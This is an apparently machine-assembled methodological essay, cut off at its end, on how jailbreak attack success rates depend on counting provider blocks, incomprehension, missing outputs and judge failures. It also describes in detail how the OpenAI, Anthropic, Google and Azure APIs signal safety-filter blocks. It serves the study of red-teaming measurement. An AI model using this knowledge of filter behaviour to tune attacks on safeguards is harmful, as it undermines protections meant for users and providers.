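# Counting API blocks, incomprehension and invalid outputs in jailbreak success rates

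## What a jailbreak success rate counts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Companies, academics and government institutes test models with many attempted jailbreaks and usually summarise the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attempts that worked. People use the ASR to rank attacks, compare the safety of models and decide whether a new defence is worth having.

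A jailbreak success rate is the fraction of tries counted as successes, but many tries end in neither a harmful answer nor a refusal. The company hosting the model may block the prompt before it reaches the model. The model may mistake the prompt for a translation exercise. The connection may drop, or the program that grades the replies may return unreadable output. Researchers differ on whether to count such tries as failures, count them as successes or exclude them, and they often don't report which they chose.

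### The parts of a test

A test starts from a list of harmful requests, called goals. AdvBench, an early list still in wide use, has 520 goals, and JBB-Behaviors, a later one, has 100. An attack is a procedure that rewrites each goal into a prompt the model is less likely to refuse, for instance by wrapping it in a story. The tester sends that prompt to the system under test, and a judge labels the reply as a success or not. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes the prompt made from a goal P as τ(P), the system's reply as L(τ(P)), and the judge's label as 1 or 0. Testers want to know whether an expert with the right definition of harm would call the reply harmful, but they use the judge as a substitute because asking an expert thousands of times is impractical.

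Judges come in three main types. Keyword matching looks for stock refusal phrases and scores any reply without one as a success. A trained classifier is a model that researchers have fitted to labelled replies specifically for judging. A language model with a rubric takes the goal and the reply and grades the reply against written criteria, such as whether it refuses and how specific it is.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on how replies are scored. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small models with 50 goals each. The mean ASR was 68.3% with keyword matching, 20.0% with a classifier and 26.8% with a rubric. For prompts in low-resource languages, it was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with the rubric. Nobody had labelled those replies by hand, so the figures show that the methods disagree but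 not which is most accurate. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared evaluators with human labels on 400 replies. The best rubric-based judge, JADES, agreed with the labels 92.3% of the time, and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. The team behind JADES also assembled those 400 replies, which is a reason for some caution, although JADES also came first on another team's set.

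*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 264 goals across eleven kinds of hazard, with results for eleven attacks on eight models. Each model also received every goal unmodified. Unsafe replies made up 11.08% of the answers to the unmodified requests and 18.65% of the answers to the rewritten ones.

### One attempt, from prompt to label

An attempt is one prompt sent once to the system under test. It can stop at several points before it receives a label.

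A prompt first goes through the provider's input filter, if there is one. Companies that sell access to a model through an API, an interface for other people's programs, often run a separate classifier over incoming prompts. In a provider-side block, the classifier flags the prompt, the model never runs, and the tester gets an error or a stock message. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts defences into six stages, from the model's training to an "output guard". Of these, the guards on the live system's input and output are meant to block.

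If the API doesn't block a prompt, the model may supply the harmful content, decline, or give a harmless but relevant response, such as an explanation of why the activity is dangerous. It may also fail to understand the request and respond with a translation of the prompt, a reply about another subject, or word salad, all of which count as incomprehension.

The output filter then scans the model's response and may withhold it. The tester sees a block in this case too, even though the model may have complied in full.

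Timeouts, rate limits and withdrawn models all leave the tester with a missing output, and so can a low length limit. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and both the reasoning and the answer count toward the same limit on tokens (word fragments). Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that one OpenAI model needed a limit of 1,024 tokens to return any visible text and another needed 2,048. A tester who set the limit lower could get empty replies with no error message to explain them.

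In the last step, a judge assesses the reply. If the judge is itself a language model, it may refuse to handle the harmful text, or give its verdict in prose that the tester's program cannot read. One of Jordan's judges had a safety filter that failed silently, returning an empty string. Jordan retried with shorter and shorter excerpts of the reply and, if every one came back empty, recorded the verdict as missing, under the label "blocked judgement". Missing verdicts were very rare in Jordan's main experiment, at 2 of 32,400, but they can be common. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of 25 judge models on ordinary grading tasks, reports almost no refusals for most of them, but on one task a Claude Sonnet judge refused 24.7% of calls and gave malformed output on another 22.4%.

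### Six outcomes

Sorting attempts by where and how they stopped gives six outcomes. Each symbol stands for a number of attempts.

| Symbol | Outcome | Where it arises | What the tester has in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Success | Model | A reply that the judge labels as a working jailbreak |
| R | Understood non-success | Model | A refusal, or a harmless reply that is on topic |
| B | Provider-side block | Input or output filter | An error, a stock message or a stop flag |
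| U | Incomprehension | Model | A reply showing that the model did not grasp the request |
| M | Missing output | Network, host or settings | No usable reply, for a technical reason |
| J | Judge failure | Judge | A usable reply without a valid label |

Every attempt falls under exactly one heading, so the six add up to the number of attempts made:

N = S + R + B + U + M + J

R includes more than refusals. A model that answers a request for a weapon with some general history has understood the question but hasn't helped, so its answer counts the same in a success rate as "I can't assist with that". Someone studying refusal itself would want to separate the two kinds of response, but separating them doesn't change the success rate.

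The border between S and R depends on how harmful a reply must be to count as a success. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) had a language model label each reply as HARMFUL, PARTIAL, REFUSAL or CONFUSED. The pooled success rate over seven models was 29.1% when both HARMFUL and PARTIAL replies counted as successes, and 2.6% when only HARMFUL replies did. They report choosing the broader rule after seeing the results, and they had not yet validated the model's labels against human labels.

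J covers attempts without a label, which is a separate problem from attempts with a wrong one. A wrong label leaves N alone and moves an attempt from one heading to another, say from R to S. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If a share α of replies are truly successes, the judge will on average report

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different mistakes on the two. The formula is also useful for checking published error rates. Maple and colleagues found that their automated judge flagged 37.9% of harmless replies in a hand-labelled sample and caught 83.6% of the harmful ones. A judge with those error rates across the whole benchmark could not report a rate below 37.9%, yet the benchmark's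 figure under attack is 18.65%, so the sample's error rates cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole.

When nobody tracks U separately, the type of judge also determines whether it counts as S or R. A garbled reply contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, noticed this with small models whose replies had nothing to do with the prompt, and switched to a classifier because the rule-based rate was "noticeably inflated". Under the rubric of StrongREJECT, a widely used grading scheme, the judge must instead treat a reply with no relevant content as a refusal.

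### The formula and its undefined total

The textbook definition of the rate is short:

ASR = successes ÷ total

The all-attempts rate is S ÷ N, where N includes all six outcomes. Published definitions rarely specify whether their total includes all six. Niloy and Rahaman divide by "total prompts" and Yi and colleagues by the total number of jailbreak prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses the total number of conversations, *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses "the number of evaluation examples", and the MLCommons benchmark uses the number of evaluated responses.

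These terms mean the same thing only when every prompt yields a reply and every reply gets a label. A prompt that the provider blocked is still a prompt, so "total prompts" read literally keeps B, M and J in the denominator. The MLCommons wording seems to leave out M and J, since a timeout is hardly an evaluated response, while B could be counted or left out. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses both readings in one definition, describing the rate as a proportion of responses but dividing by the 520 queries of AdvBench. In *ACTR* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, an attempt scores 1 if the reply fulfils the malicious request and 0 if the model refuses. The denominator is the whole set of queries, but a query that ends in B, U, M or J has no defined score.

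Some of this loose wording is harmless. Niloy and Rahaman ran their models locally, where no provider could block anything, so B is zero and M should be small. Local models still produce replies that miss the point, and judges still fail. Niloy and Rahaman also tried Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, as a judge and had to discard its output as unusable. The loose wording does the most harm in tests of commercial services, where all six outcomes can occur.

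Where papers state a rule, the rules conflict. The keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts provider blocks and API errors as refusals, and never counts a reply under ten characters as a success. The refusal screen in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) classifies an empty output as a non-refusal. That screen measures only refusal, and a non-refusal there does not establish harmful compliance. But under its rule, defining success as non-refusal, as keyword matching does, would count empty outputs as jailbreaks.

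Jordan's rule is the easiest to follow. It keeps every trial in the denominator and counts a missing verdict as non-compliance. *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 76.02% over 1,960 planned evaluations, and also reports that 89.85% of those evaluations received a definite judgement. About 200 therefore did not, and leaving them out would raise the success rate. Most papers don't report how many evaluations received a definite judgement. Chouldechova and colleagues, after reviewing the literature, call definitions of ASR "frequently ambiguous" and add that the released code often omits the computation, so readers can't recover the rule from it either.

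### Attempts and goals

The total is also ambiguous because it can count either attempts or goals. Testers often try each goal several times, and they can then report the share of attempts that worked or the share of goals on which at least one attempt worked. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attempts, while published figures usually give a share of goals.

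The success rate per attempt can differ widely from the rate per goal. Suppose a tester tries 100 goals five times each and gets 50 successes. The rate per attempt is 50 out of 500, or 10%. The rate per goal could be as low as 10%, if all the successes come from the same ten goals, or as high as 50%, if each comes from a different goal.

The success rate per goal also rises with the number of tries, regardless of how good the attack is. If each try has an independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 replies per goal and its rival scored 31% with one. A goal with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison is very weak evidence of which method is better. Luo and Han found the same rise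 without any attack when they sent plain harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open model. The share of goals with at least one success was 58% with 5 queries per goal, 83% with 15, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80. They propose giving all attacks of one type the same query budget.

Judge errors accumulate over repeated tries in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly and independently counts 1% of failed replies as jailbreaks would mark about 39.5% of goals as jailbroken after 50 tries each, even if every reply was harmless.

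When a success rate counts goals, blocks, missing outputs and judge failures matter only for goals with no success, because one success settles a goal regardless of the other outcomes. Testers normally record a goal with nine refusals and one timeout as failed, though nobody knows what the tenth reply would have been. They also record a goal with ten timeouts as failed, unless they exclude it. The final percentage doesn't show either case, and a tester who kept only the result for each goal cannot tell them apart later.

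## How leaving attempts out changes the rate

Removing failed attempts from the denominator raises a jailbreak success rate, and the increase depends only on the share removed. When a provider blocks many prompts or a model misreads many, the increase can be larger than the gap between the two models a tester wants to compare.

### Dividing by the share kept

Starting from the all-attempts rate, S ÷ N, suppose a tester removes X attempts, none of which succeeded. The exclusion rate e is X ÷ N, and N × (1 − e) attempts remain, so

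adjusted rate = S ÷ (N − X) = all-attempts rate ÷ (1 − e)

Dropping 5% of attempts multiplies the rate by about 1.05, dropping 20% by 1.25, dropping half by 2, and dropping 90% by 10. Leaving out a few timeouts therefore barely changes the rate, but leaving out blocked prompts can change it greatly if a filter stops most of them.

*BioDisclose* (2026) tested five commercial systems with 480 prompts about the misuse of biology. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave detailed restricted information in 103 replies, and the provider blocked 93 requests (19.4%). The success rate is 21.5% over all requests and 26.6% if the blocked ones are left out, which is 1.24 times as high. Leaving them out raises the rate by the same factor at the study's other two levels of severity, from 26.5% to 32.8% for any disclosure and from 0.8% to 1.0% for a complete procedure. The factor doesn't depend on how strict the judge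 is, provided that no removed attempt counts as a success.

The adjusted rate matches the success rate the model would have shown across all prompts only if the removed attempts would have succeeded as often as the rest. It is too high if a filter mostly catches crude prompts that the model would have refused anyway, and too low if the filter catches the most effective prompts.

Some exclusion rules remove successes as well, for instance a rule that drops a whole group of prompts because many models misread them. If a is the all-attempts rate and q is the success rate among the removed attempts, the adjusted rate becomes

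(a − e × q) ÷ (1 − e)

Leaving attempts out raises the success rate if the omitted attempts succeeded less often than attempts overall, and lowers it if they succeeded more often. For example, suppose 120 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 12.0%. Removing 100 attempts that include 30 of the successes leaves 90 successes in 900 attempts, a rate of 10.0%.

Counting a class of attempts as successes adds to the rate instead of multiplying it, as leaving them out does. If replies that miss the point make up a share u of all attempts and a keyword judge scores every one as a jailbreak, the rate rises from a to a + u. The relative error is largest for the models that resist best. For example, if the true rate is 1% and 15% of replies miss the point, leaving those replies out gives 1.2%, while counting them as successes gives 16%.

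### One set of results, five rates

In an invented example, a tester makes 1,000 attempts on Model A, a commercial system. The attempts produce 120 successes, 380 refusals or harmless replies, 300 provider-side blocks, 150 replies showing incomprehension and 50 missing outputs. The judge labels every reply, so there are no judge failures.

| Rule (illustrative figures) | Calculation | Rate for model A |
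|---|---|---|
| Keep every attempt | 120 ÷ 1,000 | 12.0% |
| Drop missing outputs | 120 ÷ 950 | 12.6% |
| Drop missing outputs and incomprehension | 120 ÷ 800 | 15.0% |
| Drop missing outputs, incomprehension and blocks | 120 ÷ 500 | 24.0% |
| Keep every attempt, count incomprehension as success | 270 ÷ 1,000 | 27.0% |

The rate doubles across the first four calculations, even though the 120 harmful answers, the model, the attack and the definition of harm stay the same. A tester can also combine rules. Dropping blocks and missing outputs as technical noise, then running a keyword judge over the remaining 650 replies, would give a rate of 270 ÷ 650, or 41.5%.

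The effect of each exclusion on the rate depends on the order of removal. In the table, the 300 blocks are removed last, which raises the rate by nine points, from 15.0% to 24.0%. Removing them first would raise it by only about five points, from 12.0% to 17.1%, because the denominator is still large at that stage. The table therefore doesn't show how many points blocks account for. Only the total effect of a set of exclusions is well defined, and it follows from their combined share of attempts, here 50%.

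### When two models change places

Model B, also invented, runs without a provider filter. Its 1,000 attempts gave 150 successes, 750 refusals or harmless replies, 50 replies showing incomprehension and 50 missing outputs. Model B looks easier to jailbreak than model A when all attempts count, with a success rate of 15.0% against 12.0%. It still does when the tester leaves out missing outputs and incomprehension, at 16.7% against 15.0%. If the tester leaves out blocks too, model A looks easier to jailbreak, because its rate rises to 24.0% while model B, which has no blocks, stays at 16.7%. Model A also looks easier to jailbreak when all attempts count but a keyword judge treats incomprehension as success, at 27.0% against 20.0%.

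The general condition follows from the division. Let model A have the lower all-attempts rate. Exclusion reverses the order when

(share kept for B) ÷ (share kept for A) > (all-attempts rate of B) ÷ (all-attempts rate of A)

In the example, the tester keeps 90% of model B's attempts and 50% of model A's, a ratio of 1.8. Before these exclusions, model B's success rate is 15% and model A's is 12%, a ratio of 1.25. The order reverses because the first ratio is larger than the second. With model B's exclusions fixed at 10%, the order reverses once the tester excludes more than 28% of model A's attempts. Removing the same share from both models cannot reverse the order, however large that share is. If the tester instead counts a class of attempts as successes, the order reverses when model A's excess in that class is larger than the gap in success rates. Model A has ten percentage points more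 incomprehension than model B and trailed by three, so counting incomprehension as success also reverses the order.

In practice, too few attempts are often excluded to change the order of the models. In *BioDisclose*, GPT-5.6-Sol had the second-lowest rate, at 21.5%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no blocks, at 36.7%. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate would have exceeded Gemini's only if more than 41% of its attempts had been excluded, and 19.4% were. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents in a company stay within their authority, had few exclusions. Dropping the cases with provider blocks raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 0.72 points, lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.07, and left the order of the models unchanged. The choice of whether to excuse agents that had only read data without permission moved scores by up to 33.3 points and changed the order.

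When a reversal happens, both rankings can be correct, because the two rates measure different things. The all-attempts rate estimates the chance that a prompt sent to the service produces a harmful answer. The rate after all three exclusions estimates that chance given that the prompt passed the filter, a reply arrived and the model understood the request. Statisticians call the quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues liken mixing estimands to a medical trial comparing three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise but would not make them comparable.

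### Fewer attempts, less precision

Exclusion also shrinks the sample. For a rate p measured on n independent attempts, the standard error, the usual measure of sampling error, is the square root of p(1 − p) ÷ n. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate. For the invented model A, the interval is 12.0% ± 2.0 points on all 1,000 attempts and 24.0% ± 3.7 points on the 500 that remain after exclusion.

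Much of that widening is a change of scale. The estimate still rests on 120 successes, so its standard error has nearly doubled along with the rate and is still about 8% of it. But the tester loses precision compared with the test they planned. If all 1,000 attempts had reached the model and drawn an intelligible reply, a rate of 24.0% would have had a margin of 2.6 points. To get that margin when half of all attempts drop out, the tester has to make 2,000 attempts.

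A tester could publish either ranking as statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, even though excluding attempts reverses the order. Model B's lead of 3.0 points on all attempts has a standard error of about 1.5, so it just passes. Model A's lead of 7.3 points after exclusion has a standard error of about 2.3, so it passes easily.

These margins assume independent attempts, but attempts in a jailbreak test are often variants of one another. The 480 prompts in *BioDisclose* come from 24 scenarios, each written in twenty ways. Treating the prompts as independent would give GPT-5.6-Sol's 21.5% an interval of roughly 17.8% to 25.1%. *BioDisclose* resampled whole scenarios and got 13.8% to 29.6%, which is more than twice as wide. If a filter tends to block all the variants of a scenario together, excluding blocked attempts can remove whole scenarios, which reduces precision more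 than losing the same number of prompts spread across scenarios.

*EnigmaForge* (2026) shows how much leaving out blocked attempts can shrink a sample, although this benchmark of questions hidden in stories measures ability, not resistance to jailbreaks. A content filter blocked 585 of the 600 attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, and one more failed in transmission. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the remaining 14. Counting the blocks as zeros would lower its score to about 2%. Several of the 14 were among the hardest questions in the set, so the high scores do not come from the filter letting through only easy ones. Still, 14 attempts are too few to estimate any rate well. In a jailbreak test, 14 attempts without a success would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 19%.

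Excluding attempts doesn't change a rate of zero, but it makes that zero weaker evidence because fewer attempts support it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many attempts without a harmful reply a tester needs. If the worrying harm rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, seeing no harmful replies to 138 prompts halves the odds in favour of the worrying rate, and seeing none to 458 prompts cuts them to a tenth. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would give no harmful replies to 299 prompts less than 5% of the time.

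AdvBench's 520 goals, tried once each, meet all three standards. If a filter blocked half of them, the 260 that reached the model would meet only the lowest. The smaller sample matters for a claim about the model behind the filter, but all 520 still count for a claim about the whole service, since blocking is one way the service can avoid doing harm.

### Goals tried several times

When testers try each goal repeatedly and report the share of goals with at least one success, dividing by 1 − e no longer always works. The result depends on what happens after a block. Let b be the chance that the filter blocks a try, p the chance that a try succeeds once past the filter, and K the number of tries per goal.

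If blocked tries use up the budget and each try has its own independent chance of a block, a single try succeeds with probability (1 − b)p. The share of goals with a success is then

1 − (1 − (1 − b)p)^K

If the tester replaces every blocked attempt until K attempts have reached the model, the filter no longer affects the success rate, and the usual formula, 1 − (1 − p)^K, applies.

If the filter always blocks the same prompts, and the tester sends one fixed prompt per goal, a share b of the goals can never succeed, and the rest have the full K tries:

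(1 − b) × (1 − (1 − p)^K)

The table uses invented values of b = 0.8 and p = 0.1.

| Tries per goal (illustrative figures) | Blocked tries use up the budget, blocks independent | Blocked tries replaced | Same prompts always blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 65.1% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 99.5% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 100.0% | 20.0% |

With ten tries, the same model and the same 80% block rate give 65.1% if blocked tries are replaced. If blocked tries count as failures, the rate is 18.3% when blocks are independent and 13.0% when the filter always blocks the same prompts. Replacement requires more tries, because getting ten past the filter takes fifty on average when blocks are independent. An attacker who can send only ten prompts faces one of the lower figures. The old rule holds only when the filter always blocks the same prompts, where dropping the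 blocked goals divides 13.0% by 0.2 and gives 65.1%. With independent blocks, replacement raises the rate by a factor of about 3.6 at ten tries and by less as tries increase, since repeated tries eventually get past the filter.

The gap between 18.3% and 13.0% may seem odd, because the average try succeeds 2% of the time in both cases. What differs is how the successes are spread over goals. Under independent blocks every goal has a 2% chance per try. Under fixed blocks a fifth of the goals have a 10% chance and the others have none, so further tries on the blocked goals are wasted, while many of the reachable goals succeed more than once and count only once. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the general rule from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions. If θ is a goal's chance of success per try, then

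average of (1 − θ)^K ≥ (1 − average of θ)^K

The left side is the true share of goals that fail every time, and the right side is the share a tester would calculate from the average alone. So for the same average success, the success rate over K tries is lower when goals vary in difficulty than when they are equally hard. Unreachable goals also cap the rate, at 20% in the table. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) reaches the same result for security testing, where using the average difficulty makes repeated assessment look more thorough than it is.

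Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of spread when they sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings, with 49 replies to each prompt at each setting. The average success rate per reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, the settings that make replies most random. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more moved from almost no chance to a small one, and small chances add up over repeated tries.

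*Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), a study of search ranking, not jailbreaks, found blocks that were closer to the fixed case than the independent one. Google blocked 409 of 6,003 queries to one of its models, and sending the same query again did not help. The blocks depended on content. In one test set, a German forum page appeared in 61 blocked queries and in no answered ones. An attack that rewrites its prompt for every try would probably fall between the two columns, since each version gives the filter something new to classify.

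Blocks also create unequal budgets when a filter catches one attack more often than another. Results from Nguyen and colleagues, who had no provider filter, suggest how much budgets can matter. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for a story-based attack. When the researchers gave the story-based attack five replies per goal instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, the story-based attack led by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack lost starting points as well as replies, so budget size cannot explain the whole change.

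Estimating a K-try rate from logged attempts brings in the denominator once more. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses an estimator that counts combinations. If c of n tries on a goal succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. Simulations in the paper show that the obvious shortcut, putting the observed rate c ÷ n into 1 − (1 − p)^k, is biased.

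In an invented example, a tester makes 20 tries at one goal. The filter blocks ten and two succeed. For k = 5, the estimator gives 44.7% if n includes the blocked tries and 77.8% if it leaves them out. The shortcut gives 41.0% and 67.2%. The estimator works only when n is at least k, so a tester who drops the ten blocked tries can't use it to estimate the success rate for budgets above ten tries.

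Some testers average success rates across goals instead of requiring at least one success. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of professional spreadsheet work, tries each of 70 tasks up to five times, drops attempts that end in an error, and averages the tasks' pass rates. Every task then has equal weight, however few of its attempts remain. Using this method in a jailbreak test can change the result a great deal. For example, a test might try two goals ten times each. The first goal has one success in ten valid tries, and the second has nine blocked tries and one success. The goals' success rates are 10% and 100%, which average 55%, although only 2 of the 11 valid tries (18.2%) and 2 of all 20 tries (10.0%) succeeded.

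### Crossing a pass mark

When a jailbreak has to reach a pass mark, leaving out a few attempts can change whether it qualifies. Suppose a tester calls a jailbreak reliable only if it works on at least 75% of 72 goals, as in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). In an invented result, the jailbreak works on 50 goals, and the provider blocks six of the others on every try. The success rate over all 72 goals is 69.4%, which is too low to qualify. Leaving out the six blocked goals raises it to 75.8%, which is enough.

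If a jailbreak works on S goals, the number of failed goals a tester must exclude to reach a pass mark t is the total minus S ÷ t, rounded up. Here that is 72 − 50 ÷ 0.75, or 5.3, so the tester must exclude six, because excluding five leaves the rate at 74.6%. Without exclusions, the jailbreak would need to work on 54 goals, four more than it did.

The exclusion moves the rate by 6.3 points. The standard error of a 69.4% rate on 72 independent goals is 5.4 points, so a different sample of goals could also have changed the verdict. Adding goals would reduce that uncertainty, but the effect of the exclusion stays the same size as long as the filter blocks one goal in twelve.

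## How to recognise a provider-side block

A tester has to recognise and count blocks before working out how they affect a success rate. A blocked prompt may return an error, a response marked as successful but containing no text, a reply that breaks off halfway, or a polite sentence that the model could have written itself. Server faults and low length limits produce most of the same symptoms.

### The signals of four providers

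Programs reach a hosted model over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and every response has a status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, codes in the 400s usually mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean a problem on the server. A successful response also has a field for why the text ended, which providers call the finish reason or stop reason.

On recent Claude models, a block by the safety classifiers returns status 200, the code for success, with the stop reason `refusal`, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The reply is empty if the classifier acted before any output, and a further field usually gives a category such as `cyber` or `bio`. Despite its name, this stop reason marks a classifier's decision. When Claude itself declines, it writes an ordinary text reply, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains. A program that checks only for errors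 will miss the classifier's blocks, and batch jobs mark them as `succeeded`.

The category matters because some blocks are unrelated to the harmful goal. Anthropic's classifiers also block prompts that ask a model to write out its internal reasoning, under the category `reasoning_extraction`. An attack whose wording asks for that could be blocked even if its goal were harmless.

Microsoft's Azure service, which hosts OpenAI's models, reports blocked prompts and blocked replies differently. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt returns status 400 with the code `content_filter`, while a blocked reply returns status 200 with `content_filter` as the finish reason and usually no text. Microsoft's example of a blocked prompt has the message "The response was filtered", so a tester who sorts by message would mistake it for a blocked reply. If one call requests several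 replies, each has its own finish reason, so the same call can produce both a block and a success.

Google reports blocks differently on Google Cloud and the Gemini API. For Google Cloud, Google's *Safety and content filters* lists a `blockReason` for blocked prompts and finish reasons such as `SAFETY` and `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` for blocked replies. According to Google's guide to processing blocked responses, a blocked prompt returns no candidate replies, and a blocked reply returns a candidate with the text missing. For the Gemini API, Google's *Safety settings* gives status 400 for both blocked prompts and blocked replies. The codes `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` and `blocklist` mean that the filter blocked the prompt, but `safety` can mean that it blocked either the prompt or the reply.

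Google Cloud also has stop codes that don't necessarily indicate harmful content. `RECITATION` marks a reply that may repeat source material, and `OTHER` is a catch-all that Google's page associates with unsupported languages. Researchers testing prompts in low-resource languages could get `OTHER` stops and misreport them as safety blocks.

OpenAI's signals are the most scattered. When a filter removes text from a reply, the API returns the finish reason `content_filter`, according to OpenAI's API reference. Blocks on prompts arrive as errors. In the forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a user posted an error with the type `invalid_request_error` and the code `invalid_prompt`. The message mentioned a possible breach of the usage policy, but a program that logged only the type would count it as a malformed request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* lists another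 code, `cyber_policy`, for models that the company rates as highly capable at hacking. This error can also arrive partway through a reply.

| Service | Block before generation | Block on the output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Error with code `invalid_prompt` or `cyber_policy` | Finish reason `content_filter`, or a `cyber_policy` error mid-reply |
| Anthropic API | Status 200, stop reason `refusal`, no text | Status 200, stop reason `refusal`, sometimes partial text |
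| Google, Gemini API | Status 400 with `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content`, `blocklist` or `safety` | Status 400 with `safety` |
| Google Cloud | `blockReason` set, no candidate replies | Finish reason such as `SAFETY`, text missing |
| Microsoft Azure | Status 400 with `content_filter` | Status 200, finish reason `content_filter`, usually no text |

### What a block reveals about the model

If the filter stopped the prompt, the model never ran, so the tester can't tell from the block whether it would have complied. To find out, they would have to send the same prompt to the same model without the filter. Google allows this in part, since its adjustable filters are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models, but some built-in protections always stay on. Two testers of the same Gemini model can therefore record very different numbers of blocks if one of them changes a setting.

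A block on the output is better evidence of compliance, since the model wrote something that a classifier flagged as harmful, but it isn't proof. A classifier might flag a refusal that repeats the wording of the request, and Anthropic warns that benign work in biology or cybersecurity can trigger its classifiers. Google Cloud returns scores along with the block, which helps a little. In Google's example, the filter gave the withheld reply a 0.95 probability of being dangerous but only medium severity, so a strict jailbreak judge might not have counted it as a success.

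Part of a blocked reply sometimes reaches the user. With streaming, where the provider sends text as the model writes it, Azure keeps sending segments until its filter detects a problem. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output, but a jailbreak tester should keep it and pass it to the judge, because an attacker would already have read it. If the judge finds a working answer in the fragment, the attempt belongs under S, not B. Without streaming, Azure usually returns nothing from the same blocked reply, so the same attack on the same model can count as a success with streaming and a block without it.

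OpenAI may also delay a streamed response while it runs extra checks. According to OpenAI's guide to safety checks, if a check fails, the request stops and no text appears. The tester then cannot tell whether the model had written anything.

### Failures that look like blocks

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each in a simulated attack on a test server. An early draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4, but a later audit of the logs found no refusals by Claude.

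The mistake came from the rules for detecting refusals. Erdem's program recorded a refusal when a Gemini response had a `SAFETY` finish reason or a block reason, and when an OpenAI response had the finish reason `content_filter` or any text in a separate refusal field. With Anthropic, it recorded a refusal for any status other than 200, except rate limits. That night, 91 of 1,135 calls returned status 529, which means Anthropic's servers were overloaded. The program recorded these as refusals instead of retrying the calls, and the errors cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs.

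Several observations pointed to overload. All 91 responses contained the same overload message. They took about half a second, compared with 2.2 to 5.0 seconds for real replies. The errors came in clusters, with one following another 88% of the time. Other developers reported them during the same hours. In one run, Claude had cooperated for four steps under the same system prompt before the fifth call failed.

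The message is conclusive, and the other evidence would be much weaker without it. An input filter would also respond quickly, because it acts before the model runs, and it could have been triggered by text in the fifth call that was not in the earlier four. Even a cluster of rejected calls is ambiguous, because a provider that suspends an account will also reject one call after another.

Erdem's rule for Anthropic looks for status codes other than 200, so it would count every overload as a refusal and miss every classifier block, which arrives with status 200. The OpenAI rule merges two outcomes that a jailbreak test needs to separate, the provider's block, marked by `content_filter`, and the model's own refusal, which appears in the refusal field.

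Length limits cause similar confusion because providers label finish reasons differently. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, had models play a guessing game over sets of up to 1,024 encyclopedia paragraphs. The program checked for `max_tokens`, Anthropic's label for a reply that hit its limit, which did not match Gemini's `MAX_TOKENS`. As a result, it treated fragments of unfinished reasoning as moves in 33 of 68 games. Gemini lost all eight of the largest games, but won six of them when Potash reran them at a lower reasoning setting. A jailbreak tester who searches for `content_filter` but forgets `SAFETY` or `refusal` would make the same kind of error.

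An empty reply can also occur without a block. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes replies of two or three tokens with no content and the stop reason `end_turn`. These occur when Claude ends its turn without adding anything, usually after using a tool.

### Stock refusal sentences

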